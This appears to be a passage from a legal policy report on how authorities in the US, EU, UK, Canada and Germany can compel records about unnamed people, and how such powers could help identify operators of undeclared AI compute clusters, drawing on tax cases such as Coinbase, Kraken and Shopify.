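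A state with its own law on advanced AI may have an advantage over the federal agencies. California's law on frontier models, in effect since January 2026, imposes transparency duties on developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the state's attorney general enforces it. The law could supply the underlying duty that federal law lacks. If the attorney general had good evidence that an unknown developer had released such a model without publishing the required information, there would at least be an arguable case for subpoenaing a cloud provider. However, the threshold is so high that the law would miss most hidden clusters.

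### Article 91 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes an AI-specific power to demand information. Article 91 lets the European Commission request documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is a model that can perform a wide range of tasks, such as the ones behind popular chatbots. The provider is the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Commission doesn't need a judge's approval, but it must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. A provider that ignores the request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

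The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The amendments that the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 postponed the main duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

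If the Commission believed that an unknown company had trained a powerful model on rented chips and was offering it in Europe without the required documentation, Article 91 would not let it make the cloud company reveal the customer. The article allows requests to "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned", and renting out computers does not make a company the provider of whatever its customers build. Other provisions support this reading. Article 101 allows fines only on providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission could not punish a cloud company that declined to answer. Independent experts who warn the Commission about a dangerous model must also give a contact point for its provider.

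Two arguments support a wider reading, but neither is strong. Article 91 covers "any additional information" that the Commission needs to assess compliance, but this phrase doesn't expand the set of companies it may ask. Article 89 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, take "necessary actions" to monitor compliance. That is a weak basis for compelling a company that has no duties under this part of the Act, especially when other EU laws name third parties explicitly. The Commission can ask a cloud company to help voluntarily. It can also use Article 91 to demand information from Google, Microsoft or Amazon about the models they provide, but not about their customers' models.

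An unregistered cluster is a further problem because the AI Act regulates models and systems and imposes no general duty to declare hardware. The Act also largely excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. An operator who trains a model in a warehouse and has not yet released it may not have any duty under the Act that the Commission could investigate, whoever the operator is.

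### Market surveillance and the Digital Services Act

National authorities in the EU have broader powers over AI systems (finished products, as opposed to the models inside them). The AI Act makes these systems subject to Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. Article 14 of that regulation lets market surveillance authorities demand information about a product's supply chain and distribution, and any information they need to find out who owns a website connected with an investigation. The authority evidently does not have to know the owner's name beforehand. Each country's law determines whether the authority can act on its own or must apply to a court, and what the penalties are for refusal.

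The power still applies only to "economic operators". For AI, these include companies that develop, import or distribute a system and organisations that use it professionally. A business that resells an anonymous developer's AI product would have to say where it came from. A company that only rents out servers, supplies electricity or processes payments is not normally an economic operator. The EU's 2017 regulation on consumer protection cooperation, by contrast, requires countries to let their consumer authorities question any person, including to trace payments and identify the people involved. An authority could use that power against an anonymous seller of AI services who cheats consumers, but not to enforce the AI Act in general.

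The AI Office also has these market surveillance powers when the same provider has developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. These powers could avoid some of the limits of Article 91, but the Office would first need grounds to believe that one provider had developed both. It still could not question a company that is not an economic operator.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and other intermediaries, deals with hosts more directly. Article 10 sets out what a national authority's order for information about specific users of an online service must contain. The order must identify the user well enough for the host to find the account, but an account name or another unique identifier is enough. The host need only hand over information that it already collects to run its service. Article 10 fits the hospital case, because the investigators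 have identified an account and want to know whose it is, although a company that offers a chatbot may dispute that it is an intermediary. It does not fit the case of the missing chips, because a request for everyone who rented more than 1,000 chips does not identify a specific user.

The authority's power to demand information must come from another national or EU law, because Article 10 does not create one. That other law also determines whether a judge has to approve the order and what happens if the host refuses.

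Article 67 of the same Act does create one, and it shows how EU legislators write a power meant to reach third parties. When the Commission investigates a very large platform or search engine, it can question the company and any other business that may reasonably be aware of information about the suspected infringement. If it asks by formal decision, it can fine a business that fails to answer up to 1 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover. The Commission could therefore question a cloud company about a platform's conduct. However, it must already have designated the platform, so it always knows which company it is investigating. A similar sentence in Article 91 of the AI Act would have let the Commission question cloud companies about unknown model providers.

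### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, and its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, relies on developers' cooperation. Regulators with other responsibilities can compel disclosure. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can issue notices under the Online Safety Act 2023 demanding information from online services, businesses that support them and anyone else who appears to have information it needs. It does not need a judge's approval, and it can question the company that hosts a service without knowing who runs the service. A service provider that refuses can be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and failing to comply with a notice can also be a crime.

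Ofcom can question a wider range of people than the European Commission can under Article 91. But it can demand information only for its online safety work, which mainly concerns illegal content and the protection of children. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers some generative AI services, such as those that let users share chatbots. Ofcom could plausibly demand information about such a service if its owner were anonymous, but the Act would not cover a computing cluster that trains models and serves no users.

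Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Information Commissioner can also require any person to provide information reasonably needed to investigate a suspected breach of data protection law, and can fine anyone who refuses up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. This power is relevant to AI because many large models are trained on data about identifiable people. If there were evidence that an unknown developer had trained a model on stolen medical records, the Commissioner could require a cloud provider to disclose who had rented the machines. Evidence that someone had used a large number of chips would not be enough, because doing so does not breach data protection law.

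### Where the powers fall short

| Power | Whom the authority can question | Must it name the person it seeks? | Judge first? | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Defense Production Act survey | Any person it has identified as relevant to the study | No | No | Court order; up to $10,000 and a year in prison |
| US: export control subpoena | Any person | No | No | Court order; separate penalties for exporters' records |
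| US: FTC section 6(b) order | Most companies, but not banks | No | No | Court order; daily penalties |
| US: FTC civil investigative demand | Anyone likely to have relevant material | No | No | Court order, then contempt |
| US: state attorney general's demand | Usually anyone with relevant records | Usually not | Usually not | Varies by state |
| EU: AI Act, Article 91 | The model's provider | In effect, yes | No | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
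| EU: Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14 | Businesses that supply or professionally use the AI system | No | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 10 | Online intermediaries | No, but it must identify the account | Depends on the law behind the order | Depends on the law behind the order |
| EU: Digital Services Act, Article 67 | Very large platforms and businesses that may know of a breach | The platform, yes | No | Up to 1% of turnover |
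| UK: Online Safety Act notice | Online services and anyone who appears to have the information | No | No | For services, up to 10% of revenue or £18 million |
| UK: Data Protection Act notice | Any person, if the Commissioner suspects a breach | No | No | Up to 4% of turnover or £17.5 million |

Most of these powers allow an authority to look for somebody it cannot name, but they are not tied to large-scale AI development. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a regulator can often question a cloud company or a landlord, but only about matters within its remit, such as exports, consumer protection or online safety. Someone who buys chips lawfully and keeps quiet about them may have done nothing that any of these regulators can investigate. The EU imposes duties on the developers of powerful models, but the authority that enforces them cannot compel the businesses most likely to know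 who an unknown developer is to provide that information.

The Defense Production Act survey comes closest to filling this gap because it does not require suspicion of a breach. BIS could question chip sellers, cloud providers, and perhaps electricity suppliers, since its regulations cover companies with only an indirect connection to the technology under study. However, BIS would have to be conducting a real study of industrial capacity, and the law that authorizes the survey may expire within days.

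None of the powers in the table has a special procedure for demands about unnamed people. A US agency could ask a cloud provider for the records of several hundred unidentified customers the same way it asks a company for its own accounts. If the provider complied, no judge would consider whether the request was too broad. The US and Canadian tax authorities, by contrast, need a judge's approval before making such a demand.

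## How do tax authorities obtain records about unnamed people?

Tax authorities look for people they cannot name more often than most regulators do, because income tax depends on people reporting their own earnings. A tax authority may never have heard of someone who reports nothing, but a bank or broker may have records of that person's money. Several countries have written special rules for demanding records about unknown taxpayers. An AI regulator could not use these rules, but they are the most developed model for demanding information about an unidentified operator.

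Much of what follows concerns the John Doe summons of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). "John Doe" is American lawyers' traditional name for someone they cannot identify.

### The decaying banknotes

The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Bisceglia* (1975) began with a bank in Middlesboro, Kentucky, which sent 400 hundred-dollar notes to the Federal Reserve in two batches, ten days apart, in November 1970. The notes were falling apart, as if they had been stored badly for a long time. The Federal Reserve had received only 218 hundred-dollar notes from the bank in the previous 11 months. It told the IRS, which suspected that somebody had hidden the $40,000 to avoid tax. Bank employees could not tell an IRS agent where the notes had come from, so the agent served a summons on a bank vice-president for records that would identify the depositor.

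The vice-president refused to comply. A trial judge enforced the summons but limited it to one month's deposit slips for cash deposits of $20,000, or of $5,000 or more that included hundred-dollar notes. An appeals court then threw the summons out, ruling that the IRS must know which taxpayer it is interested in before it can demand records.

The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two. The tax code required the IRS to inquire about everyone who might owe tax, and the majority reasoned that the IRS could not do this if it first had to identify them. The IRS also did not need probable cause, as police do for a search warrant. The agent had admitted in court that the notes might have a simple explanation, and the majority saw that as a reason to inquire. It added that courts could protect depositors by refusing to enforce a summons that went too far.

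Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Powell, voted with the majority but wanted to keep the ruling narrow. He stressed that one person or firm had almost certainly deposited all the notes and that the IRS was investigating a specific event. He left open whether the agency could use a John Doe summons when it was investigating neither a particular taxpayer nor an "ascertainable group". In dissent, Justice Stewart objected that judges could not protect anyone without a measurable standard to apply.

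### The test in section 7609(f)

In the banknote case, a judge examined the summons only after the bank refused it. Congress changed this procedure in October 1976 by adding section 7609 to the tax code. Under section 7609(f), the IRS must convince a federal district court that a John Doe summons meets the statute's requirements before serving it. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Special procedures for third-party summonses* (2023), contains three requirements from the 1970s and one that Congress added in July 2019.

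The IRS must first show that it is investigating a particular person or an ascertainable group, meaning unnamed people defined clearly enough that the record-holder can tell who they are. *Special Procedures for John Doe Summonses* (2025), a section of the IRS's staff manual, gives the example of "persons who sold metal to Dealer X" in a given year, whom the dealer can look up. Under the manual, members of the group should normally share a transaction or activity connected with tax, so the IRS should not usually pursue people just because they share political beliefs or belong to the same trade association.

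The IRS must then show a reasonable basis to believe that these people may have failed, or may fail, to comply with tax law. It can point to a transaction that it has already declared non-compliant, or to an activity that makes underreporting likely. In many cases it also needs figures. In the manual's hypothetical metal example, the IRS had already investigated 40 people who sold to the dealer and found that 30 had underreported their income. The manual treats a rate of 50 per cent or more as a high degree of non-compliance, though this is not a strict minimum. By contrast, it rejects a summons for a trade association's membership list when 6 per cent of known members had failed to file returns, because that is about the national average. The IRS does not need statistics for a deposit of decaying banknotes, because the deposit is suspicious in itself.

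The third requirement is that the information, including the people's identities, is not readily available from other sources. The IRS has to consider its own files, public directories and organisations that might help voluntarily. Extra work alone may not justify a summons. The manual tells staff to show that using other sources would be impractical, for example by estimating the extra hours it would take. If public sources cover only part of the group, the IRS can still ask for the rest.

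Since 2019, the IRS has also had to tailor its request narrowly to information about the suspected failure to comply. This requirement limits how much the IRS may ask for, while the first three mostly determine whether it may ask about a group at all. The IRS manual describes it as a condition on the existing requirements, not a separate one, and government lawyers have argued that Congress only meant to ensure that the records were potentially relevant. But a federal judge gave it more weight in the Kraken case, described below.

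Two exceptions allow the IRS to avoid the test. First, section 7609 does not apply to a summons issued solely to identify the holder of a numbered account at a bank or similar institution. This resembles the hospital case, in which the regulator has an account and wants only a name, but the exception does not cover technology companies. Second, under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Tiffany Fine Arts*, the IRS can use an ordinary summons to demand customers' names from a record-holder if it is investigating the record-holder's own taxes and the names are relevant to that investigation. This applies even if the IRS also wants to investigate the customers. Under the manual, staff should consider this route before applying for a John Doe summons.

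### A hearing with one side

The court hearing is *ex parte*, which means the judge hears only from the government, not from the record-holder or anyone in the group. Section 7609 requires the judge to decide solely on the government's petition and supporting sworn statements.

When the IRS summons a named person's records from a business, it must normally notify that person within three days of serving the summons, and the person has 20 days from the notice to ask a court to cancel the summons. The IRS cannot notify people it has not identified, so the law exempts John Doe summonses from this duty. But if the business's response to the summons is still unresolved after six months, the time limits for assessing tax and bringing criminal charges stop running, and the business must notify the people affected. Customers may therefore learn of a summons only if the business resisted it.

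Only senior IRS officials can issue a John Doe summons, and lawyers at both the IRS and the Justice Department review the request first. The IRS must go to court even when a record-holder is willing to cooperate and wants a summons only as legal cover.

If the record-holder refuses to comply, the government must go back to court and show that it has a legitimate purpose, that the records may be relevant to that purpose, that it does not already have them, and that it has followed the required procedure. Courts describe this burden as slight, and a sworn declaration from the investigating agent can satisfy it.

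Customers who find out in time may be able to join this second proceeding. In *United States v. Coinbase, Inc.*, a July 2017 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge accepted that an unnamed customer could not challenge the decision to issue the summons. But she let one customer, known as John Doe 4, oppose enforcement anonymously. She reasoned that nothing in the special procedure suggested that people who happened to learn of a summons had no interest in contesting it.

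An earlier customer, Jeffrey Berns, had objected under his own name. The IRS responded that it now knew who he was and no longer needed his records, and argued that he therefore had nothing to contest. John Doe 4 offered to reveal his identity if the government promised not to do the same to him, but the government apparently refused.

### Coinbase

Coinbase is a US company where people buy and sell cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin. In November 2016, the IRS asked a court for permission to issue a summons for records about every US customer who had made a cryptocurrency transaction between 2013 and 2015. The court agreed 13 days later. According to a letter from members of Congress reported by Fortune (2017), the summons would have affected 500,000 active customers.

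The IRS wanted nine categories of records, including complete user profiles, security settings, payment methods and all correspondence with customers. Coinbase refused, so the court considered the summons again, this time with both sides present. In the July 2017 order, Judge Corley wrote that the IRS had not explained how it could legitimately use most of these records. She added that, by the IRS's reasoning, it could demand the records of every bank customer in the country, since everyone knows that some people underreport their taxes. She had approved the same summons eight months earlier, after hearing only from the government. This suggests that a judge who hears only one side can miss serious problems, at least when the law does not direct the judge to consider how much the government is requesting.

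By then, the IRS had narrowed its request to accounts with at least $20,000 of one type of transaction (buying, selling, sending or receiving) in any one year. It had also excluded customers who had only bought and held bitcoin, those whose transactions Coinbase had already reported on a particular tax form, and those whose identity the IRS already knew. This left 14,355 account holders, about 3 per cent of the 500,000, and 8.9 million transactions.

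The IRS settled on these limits after talks with Coinbase, in which it learned that most customers made only small, infrequent transactions. An IRS agent told the court that the agency would not have narrowed its request if customers had been as active as it expected. The IRS therefore got the information it needed to define a more suitable group because Coinbase resisted.

Tax Notes' *Court Grants Partial Enforcement of IRS Summons Issued to Coinbase* (2017) reproduces the final order. The main evidence of non-compliance was that more than 14,000 Coinbase customers had exceeded the $20,000 threshold, while only 800 to 900 people a year had filed electronic returns that reported a property sale likely to involve bitcoin. Coinbase objected that some customers might have filed on paper, used another form or lost money.

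These objections are reasonable but probably do not explain the whole gap. Even if different people filed each year, the electronic returns would have come from at most 2,700 people over the three years. About 83 per cent of taxpayers filed electronically, so adding paper returns would raise the total to roughly 3,250, including customers of every exchange. The gap was good evidence that many people in the group had failed to report, but it could not show which ones.

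For that reason, the judge limited the records as well as the number of people. To check whether a customer had a taxable gain and had reported it, the IRS could get the customer's name, birth date, address, taxpayer number, transaction history and account statements. It could not get correspondence, copies of passports or the results of Coinbase's identity checks. If the permitted records raised doubts about a customer, the IRS could send a second summons naming that customer, who would then receive notice.

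### Circle and Kraken

In 2021, the IRS sought similar summonses to two more cryptocurrency companies, covering 2016 to 2020. A federal judge in Massachusetts approved the first, which applied to Circle customers with at least $20,000 in transactions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Authorizes Service of John Doe Summons Seeking Identities of U.S. Taxpayers* reports that the government did not accuse Circle itself of wrongdoing, and it does not mention the judge narrowing the request.

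The second application, for customers of Kraken, met more resistance. The IRS again set the threshold at $20,000 in any one year, but this time it combined all types of transaction. Someone who bought $10,000 of bitcoin and sold $10,000 of it in the same year would be in the Kraken group but not the Coinbase group.

In his first response, published by Tax Notes as *Government Must Show Cause for Service of IRS John Doe Summons* (2021), Judge Spero thought the government had probably met the three older requirements, but he was concerned about the new narrow-tailoring condition. The IRS had asked for "complete user preferences" and all correspondence, among other things, and had justified some of these requests by saying little more than that the records might be relevant. On 31 March 2021, he gave the government two weeks to defend each category and to explain why the more invasive requests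 could not wait until it had seen the basic records. Kraken had not yet appeared in court, so the judge raised these objections himself.

In Tax Notes' *Government Argues IRS John Doe Summons Is Narrowly Tailored* (2021), the government responds by citing what happened after the Coinbase ruling. Coinbase had no taxpayer number for more than 1,300 of the customers whose records it handed over, and at first it gave no name for more than 150. Some of the names it did give were pseudonyms. Even after further work, the IRS could not identify more than 750 people, who had received over $100 million from cryptocurrency.

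The IRS could not easily follow the Coinbase judge's advice to send a second summons about these people, because it did not know their names. It would have needed another John Doe summons and another court hearing, while the time limit for assessing tax kept running. Telephone numbers and e-mail addresses would have helped, because Coinbase used them to search for customers and could not search by taxpayer number.

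The government nevertheless dropped several requests and explained why it kept others. On 5 May 2021, the judge allowed it to serve the revised summons (Tax Notes, *IRS Can Serve John Doe Summons on Kraken Crypto Exchange*, 2021). He thought any further dispute would be better resolved after hearing both sides, and left Kraken and its customers free to challenge the summons. He did not rule that every remaining category was narrow enough.

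| Record | Coinbase: enforced in 2017 | Kraken: approved for service in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Name, birth date, address and taxpayer number | Yes | Yes |
| Telephone number and e-mail address | No | Yes |
| Transaction history | Yes | Yes |
| Internet addresses used to log in | No | Yes |
| Sources of funding | No | Yes |
| Copies of identity documents | No | No |
| Answers to identity-check questionnaires | No | Employment and wealth for individuals; full answers for businesses |
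| Correspondence with the customer | No | No |
| Internal alerts about suspicious transactions | No | Yes |

The Kraken summons was therefore narrower than the government's first draft but broader than what the Coinbase judge had allowed. The two columns are not quite comparable, because the Coinbase column shows what remained of the request after a contested hearing, while the Kraken column shows what the government could ask for before one.

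### Finding out too late

James Harper opened a Coinbase account in 2013 and had emptied it by early 2016. In 2017, he signed a think tank's brief opposing the Coinbase summons, apparently without knowing that the summons covered his own account. He learned that the IRS had information about him in 2019, when it sent him a letter warning that he might not have properly reported his cryptocurrency transactions. Harper maintains that he reported everything. By the time he received the letter, Coinbase had handed over the records and the time to appeal had passed.

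Harper sued in 2020, asking the court to make the IRS return or destroy the records. A district court dismissed the case under a law that bars lawsuits to stop the government from collecting tax. In 2022, an appeals court revived it because Harper was objecting to how the IRS had gathered information, not to a tax bill. People who learn of a summons late can therefore have their challenge heard, at least in Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Puerto Rico, where the appeals court's rulings are binding.

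In *James Harper v. Charles P. Rettig* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire ruled against Harper on every point. It held that section 7609(f) gives taxpayers no right to sue the IRS for violating it, and that Harper could not use a new case to reopen the California court's decision. The judge added that Harper's complaint would have failed even if he could have reopened it.

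In *James Harper v. Daniel I. Werfel* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit upheld the dismissal but rejected the claim under section 7609(f) for a different reason. Harper had relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging US agencies, which allows a court to review only an agency's "final" actions. The judges did not consider a summons final because it comes early in an investigation, well before any decision about what a taxpayer owes, so they never examined whether the Coinbase summons had met the test. They also rejected his constitutional claims, which raise separate questions about customers' privacy in a company's records.

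The Supreme Court declined to hear Harper's appeal on 30 June 2025 without explanation, according to InvestmentNews' *Supreme Court slaps down challenge to IRS summons for Coinbase user data* (2025). Its refusal leaves the First Circuit's ruling in place without endorsing it. The refusal also does not indicate the Court's view of section 7609(f), because the appeal raised only a constitutional question, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2025) shows.

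Someone in Harper's position could still dispute a tax bill if the IRS sent one. In the Coinbase case, Judge Corley told John Doe 4 that customers could raise their complaints about unclear tax guidance at that point. But a person who owes nothing will never receive a bill, so they may never get a ruling on whether the IRS should have had the records. The best time to contest a John Doe summons is while the record-holder is still resisting it, but most of the people affected do not know about it then.

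### Other countries' tests

Canada, the United Kingdom and Germany also let tax authorities demand records about unnamed people, but their conditions differ.

| Law | Who can be sought | Suspicion needed | Other sources | Prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: tax code, section 7609(f) | A person or ascertainable group | Reasonable basis to believe that they may not comply with tax law | Information must not be readily available elsewhere | Federal judge, who hears only the government |
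| Canada: Income Tax Act, section 231.2(3) | A person or ascertainable group | None, but the purpose must be to verify compliance with the Act | No condition | Federal Court judge |
| UK: Finance Act 2008, Schedule 36, paragraph 5 | A person or class of people whose identities are unknown | Reasonable grounds to believe that they may not comply, with serious harm to tax assessment or collection likely | Information must not be readily available elsewhere | Tax tribunal, which may hear only the authority |
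| Germany: Fiscal Code, section 93(1a) | Unknown people who are identifiable in principle | Sufficient reason for the inquiry | Other reasonable measures must offer no prospect of success | None |

Canada's test for an unnamed persons requirement, its version of the John Doe summons, is the easiest to meet as written. It once resembled the American test, but in 1996 Parliament removed the criteria about suspected non-compliance and whether the information was available from other sources. Judges can still refuse permission or attach conditions, and Canadian courts have used this discretion to limit broad requests. Since 2013, the record-holder has been able to take part in the hearing.

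The British test is stricter than the American one because it also requires likely serious harm to the tax system. However, the UK has a simpler procedure for a single person whom the tax authority can single out but not name, such as the holder of a known account. Under paragraph 5A of the same schedule, the authority can demand that person's name, last known address and date of birth from a business without going to the tribunal. It does not have to suspect the person of anything, but it must reasonably need the details to check the person's tax position and have no other ready way to identify them.

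German tax offices do not need a judge's approval before demanding records. A business that receives a demand can file an objection with the tax office and then go to a tax court, so a judge examines the demand only if the business thinks it is worth contesting.

### Which parts would work for AI?

An AI regulator could define an ascertainable group much as the IRS does. "Customers who received more than 1,000 AI chips from this distributor in 2026" is as clear as "persons who sold metal to Dealer X", and the distributor could look them up. A requirement to try other sources first would also make sense. If customs records or a register of clusters already contained the names, the regulator would have little reason to demand the distributor's customer list.

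Releasing records in two stages, as the Coinbase judge did, could be useful too. A regulator looking for the 5,000 missing chips could begin with buyers' names, delivery addresses and quantities, and ask for contracts or correspondence only where those records looked inconsistent. This would keep most lawful buyers' contracts and correspondence private, but it might not reveal who controls a shell company. The first set of records would name the company, while the identity checks that the Coinbase judge withheld might name the person behind it. The IRS similarly explained in the Kraken case that it had long relied on correspondence to find the real owners of offshore companies with nominee directors. For AI, the first stage might therefore work better if it included ownership records for corporate customers and left out files about how customers use their chips.

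The reasonable-basis requirement is much harder to transfer to AI. The Coinbase evidence worked because anyone who sold bitcoin at a profit had to report it, so a large gap between the number of customers and the number of tax returns reporting bitcoin suggested that people were breaking the law. Most countries do not require anyone to declare an AI cluster, so if a distributor has sold chips to 300 companies and none of them has told the government, that does not suggest that any of them broke the law. A compulsory register would make the comparison more useful, but a buyer missing from the register might have resold the chips or have too few to reach the threshold.

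The IRS can also audit some members of a group to estimate how many of the others are breaking the law. But a country may have only a few dozen large chip buyers, and an AI regulator that had investigated three of them could infer little about the rest. The regulator would more likely have to rely on a specific suspicious event, such as a new company with no data centre buying thousands of chips. This would be closer to the banknote case than to Coinbase, and it would justify a demand about one buyer more easily than about all of them.

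Even a correct name would be less useful to an AI regulator than to the IRS. The IRS can check the name against tax returns and employers' wage reports it already holds, which often show whether the person has complied. An AI regulator would have no comparable database, so it might need to inspect a site or demand more information to find out whether the person had broken the rules.

Lawmakers who adapted the American test for AI would also have to decide what to do about the *Tiffany Fine Arts* exception. If cloud providers had their own legal duty to verify customers' identities, a regulator could request customer records while investigating a provider's compliance. Under the same exception, it could often obtain the names of unknown customers without first going to a judge.

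## When does a demand become a fishing expedition?

Lawyers call a demand a fishing expedition when an authority seems to be hoping that something will turn up. Judges use the phrase for four different defects: the authority has no reason to suspect anyone, the record-holder cannot tell whose records it must hand over, the records have little to do with the suspected breach, or finding them would take too much work. A demand can have one of these defects without the others. For example, a request for "all business customers" is clear even if the authority suspects no one. A request for a known suspect's "associates" may be too vague to obey, even if the authority has good evidence for making it.

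None of the cases below is about AI, and most concern tax.

### No reason for suspicion

US courts rarely block an agency's demand for records just because the agency has no specific suspicion of wrongdoing. In *Oklahoma Press* (1946), federal labour officials subpoenaed newspaper publishers' records to check whether they were obeying minimum wage and overtime law. The publishers objected that this was a fishing expedition and that the officials first had to prove that the law covered them. The Supreme Court disagreed. It required only that the investigation have a lawful purpose, that the records be relevant to it, and that the agency not ask for too many. So if a law required operators to report clusters above a certain size, an agency could probably demand records to find out whether a hidden cluster was that large.

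The Court went further in *Morton Salt* (1950). The Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later required them to report how they were complying, but two refused. Justice Jackson wrote that an agency may investigate because it suspects a breach, or simply because it wants assurance that there isn't one. He said courts should enforce a demand if it is within the agency's authority, it is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. His wording is broader than the case required, since the companies were already under an order and the Commission was asking about their own conduct, not their customers'.

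The four points that the IRS must prove when someone resists a summons come from *Powell* (1964). The IRS wanted to re-examine a laundry company's old tax returns after the normal time limit, when it could collect more tax only if there had been fraud. The Court did not require the IRS to show probable cause to suspect fraud, but it said that judges should refuse to help an agency that acts in bad faith, for example by using a summons to harass someone or to pressure them into settling another dispute.

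If a US agency demanded several hundred customers' records from a cloud provider, the provider would usually have to challenge the demand under *Morton Salt*. It could argue that the agency had no authority over AI clusters or that the demand was too vague. The objection that the agency suspected none of the customers would be weak unless a statute required suspicion, as the tax code does for a John Doe summons.

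Canadian tax law does not require suspicion either. Justice Régimbald reviews the history in *Minister of National Revenue v. Shopify Inc* (2025), a Federal Court case about online shops that was decided mainly on how the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) had defined the group it wanted information about. In 2007, the Federal Court of Appeal let the CRA demand records about estate agents in Montreal to check whether they had declared their commissions. The judges wrote that Parliament had permitted "a type of fishing expedition", subject to a court's approval and the conditions in the Act. In 2017, the CRA obtained permission to demand records about PayPal's business customers in Canada. International Tax Review's *Federal Court authorises CRA to obtain taxpayer information directly from PayPal Canada* calls this a classic fishing expedition, because the CRA was not acting on any particular information.

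German courts take the opposite view. They forbid tax offices from making enquiries "ins Blaue hinein" ("into the blue"), without any concrete reason. An office must be able to point to specific facts or general experience suggesting that some people in the group may not have paid their tax, but it does not need to suspect a particular person. The legislature later wrote this case law into section 93(1a) of the Fiscal Code.

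The Federal Fiscal Court applied the rule to an online marketplace in 2013. Tax investigators in Lower Saxony wanted the names, addresses, bank details and sales of local users who had sold more than €17,500 of goods in any year from 2007 to 2009. Small traders with annual turnover up to that amount could generally avoid charging value added tax. The court accepted that the investigators had enough reason to ask, and ruled that a private confidentiality agreement did not excuse the company from answering. It sent the case back to a lower court to determine whether the company had access to the data.

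The German rule would be harder for an AI regulator to satisfy than for a tax office, which can draw on long experience of traders who hide their sales. Almost nobody has experience of operators who hide compute clusters, so the regulator would need concrete facts, such as import records for 5,000 chips that are not in any declared data centre.

### An undefined group

The case closest to a search for hidden clusters is the Federal Court's *Minister of National Revenue v. Hydro-Québec* (2018), in which the CRA sought customer records from Quebec's public electricity supplier. According to Davies' *FC's Surprise Rejection of CRA Data Request*, the CRA wanted details such as names, addresses and histories of late payment. The request covered every customer that paid neither the household rate nor the rate for very large users. Hydro-Québec did not object, but Justice Roy refused permission.

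Sources differ on how many people this would have affected. Gowling WLG's *Federal Court restricts Canada Revenue Agency fishing expeditions for "Unnamed Persons"* gives 4.3 million business customers, and the Shopify judgment uses the same figure for the group. CJAD 800's *Federal Court stops tax man's fishing expedition* gives just over 300,000. The lower figure is much more plausible in a province of about eight million people, and the higher one probably includes households.

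Justice Roy objected that the utility's business customers were a generic group with no connection to tax law, although the utility could presumably have listed them from its billing system. He reasoned that if the CRA could ask for these customers just because they were businesses, nothing would limit the fishing expedition. According to a summary in the Federal Courts Reports, the CRA also had not explained why the customers formed an ascertainable group or why it was interested in them.

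The Federal Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning in *Roofmart* (2020). The CRA wanted records about building contractors who had spent at least $10,000 or $20,000 a year, depending on the period, with a roofing supplier. The supplier relied on the Hydro-Québec decision, but the court held that a generic group can still be ascertainable, that a group's size does not make it invalid, and that the CRA may survey a whole industry even if it inadvertently collects records about people it has no interest in. In 2008, the court had also upheld a demand for the identities of eBay's Canadian "PowerSellers", who sold more than a certain volume.

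Justice Régimbald reads *Roofmart* as having rejected the *Hydro-Québec* test, so the earlier case is a weak basis for refusing a clear demand just because the group is broad. Mondaq's *CRA Is Using 'Unnamed Persons Requirement' On Canadian Crypto, NFT Holders*, however, presents the two cases as the boundaries of the CRA's power.

The CRA's poor first application still delayed it for years. It tried again in 2019 and lost in 2021. In 2023, it won an appeal over whether the original refusal prevented it from making a similar request, an issue described in Canadian Lawyer's *La ministre du Revenu national c. Hydro-Québec*. It received permission for a narrower demand in June 2024, more than six years after it first applied. In that time, an AI developer could have trained several generations of models and sold the chips.

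An AI regulator would start with the utility's largest customers. The CRA left out customers on Hydro-Québec's large-power rates, which begin at 5 megawatts, so its request would have missed a site with 5,000 advanced chips, which draws around 7 megawatts. A request for every site above 5 megawatts would produce a far shorter list than the CRA's, although it would still include smelters and paper mills.

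#### The Shopify case

In April 2023, Shopify, a Canadian company whose software lets businesses run online shops, received the CRA's draft of an unnamed persons requirement covering six years of records. The parties counted 21 items in the draft, including birth dates, social insurance numbers, bank accounts, internet addresses, identity-check documents and the number and value of each year's transactions. The CRA wanted these records for "merchants" who had given a Canadian address when registering and had sold or leased something through Shopify. Hundreds of thousands of accounts had been linked to a Canadian address during those years. The CRA told the court it regarded the application as a test case.

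Justice Régimbald rejected Shopify's argument that it could not identify who was a merchant, because the company itself used the word interchangeably with "store owner" and its guidelines for legal requests defined it much as the CRA did. He added that the CRA does not have to adopt a record-holder's vocabulary. A group is ascertainable if the court and the record-holder can understand who might belong to it, even if they do not yet know everyone's identity. He considered this a low threshold that does not necessarily rise with the size of the group.

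The application failed because of another item in the draft, which requested the name of each person "associated with" an account. The draft called these people "Shopify Owners", a term that Shopify did not use and that the CRA did not explain in its evidence. The people associated with an account can include employees, contractors and former owners, so Shopify could not tell whether the CRA wanted only merchants or everyone connected with them. Shopify risked being in contempt of court if it named too few people and breaking its contracts with its customers if it named too many.

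The draft was also inconsistent about addresses. It began with merchants who had given a Canadian address "when registering", but merchants can change their address at any time, and the CRA's evidence referred to any account with a Canadian address. A shop that registered in Boston and later moved to Toronto would be in the second group but not the first. At the hearing, the CRA admitted the inconsistency and asked the judge to correct it. He refused because he could not tell which group the CRA had meant to request.

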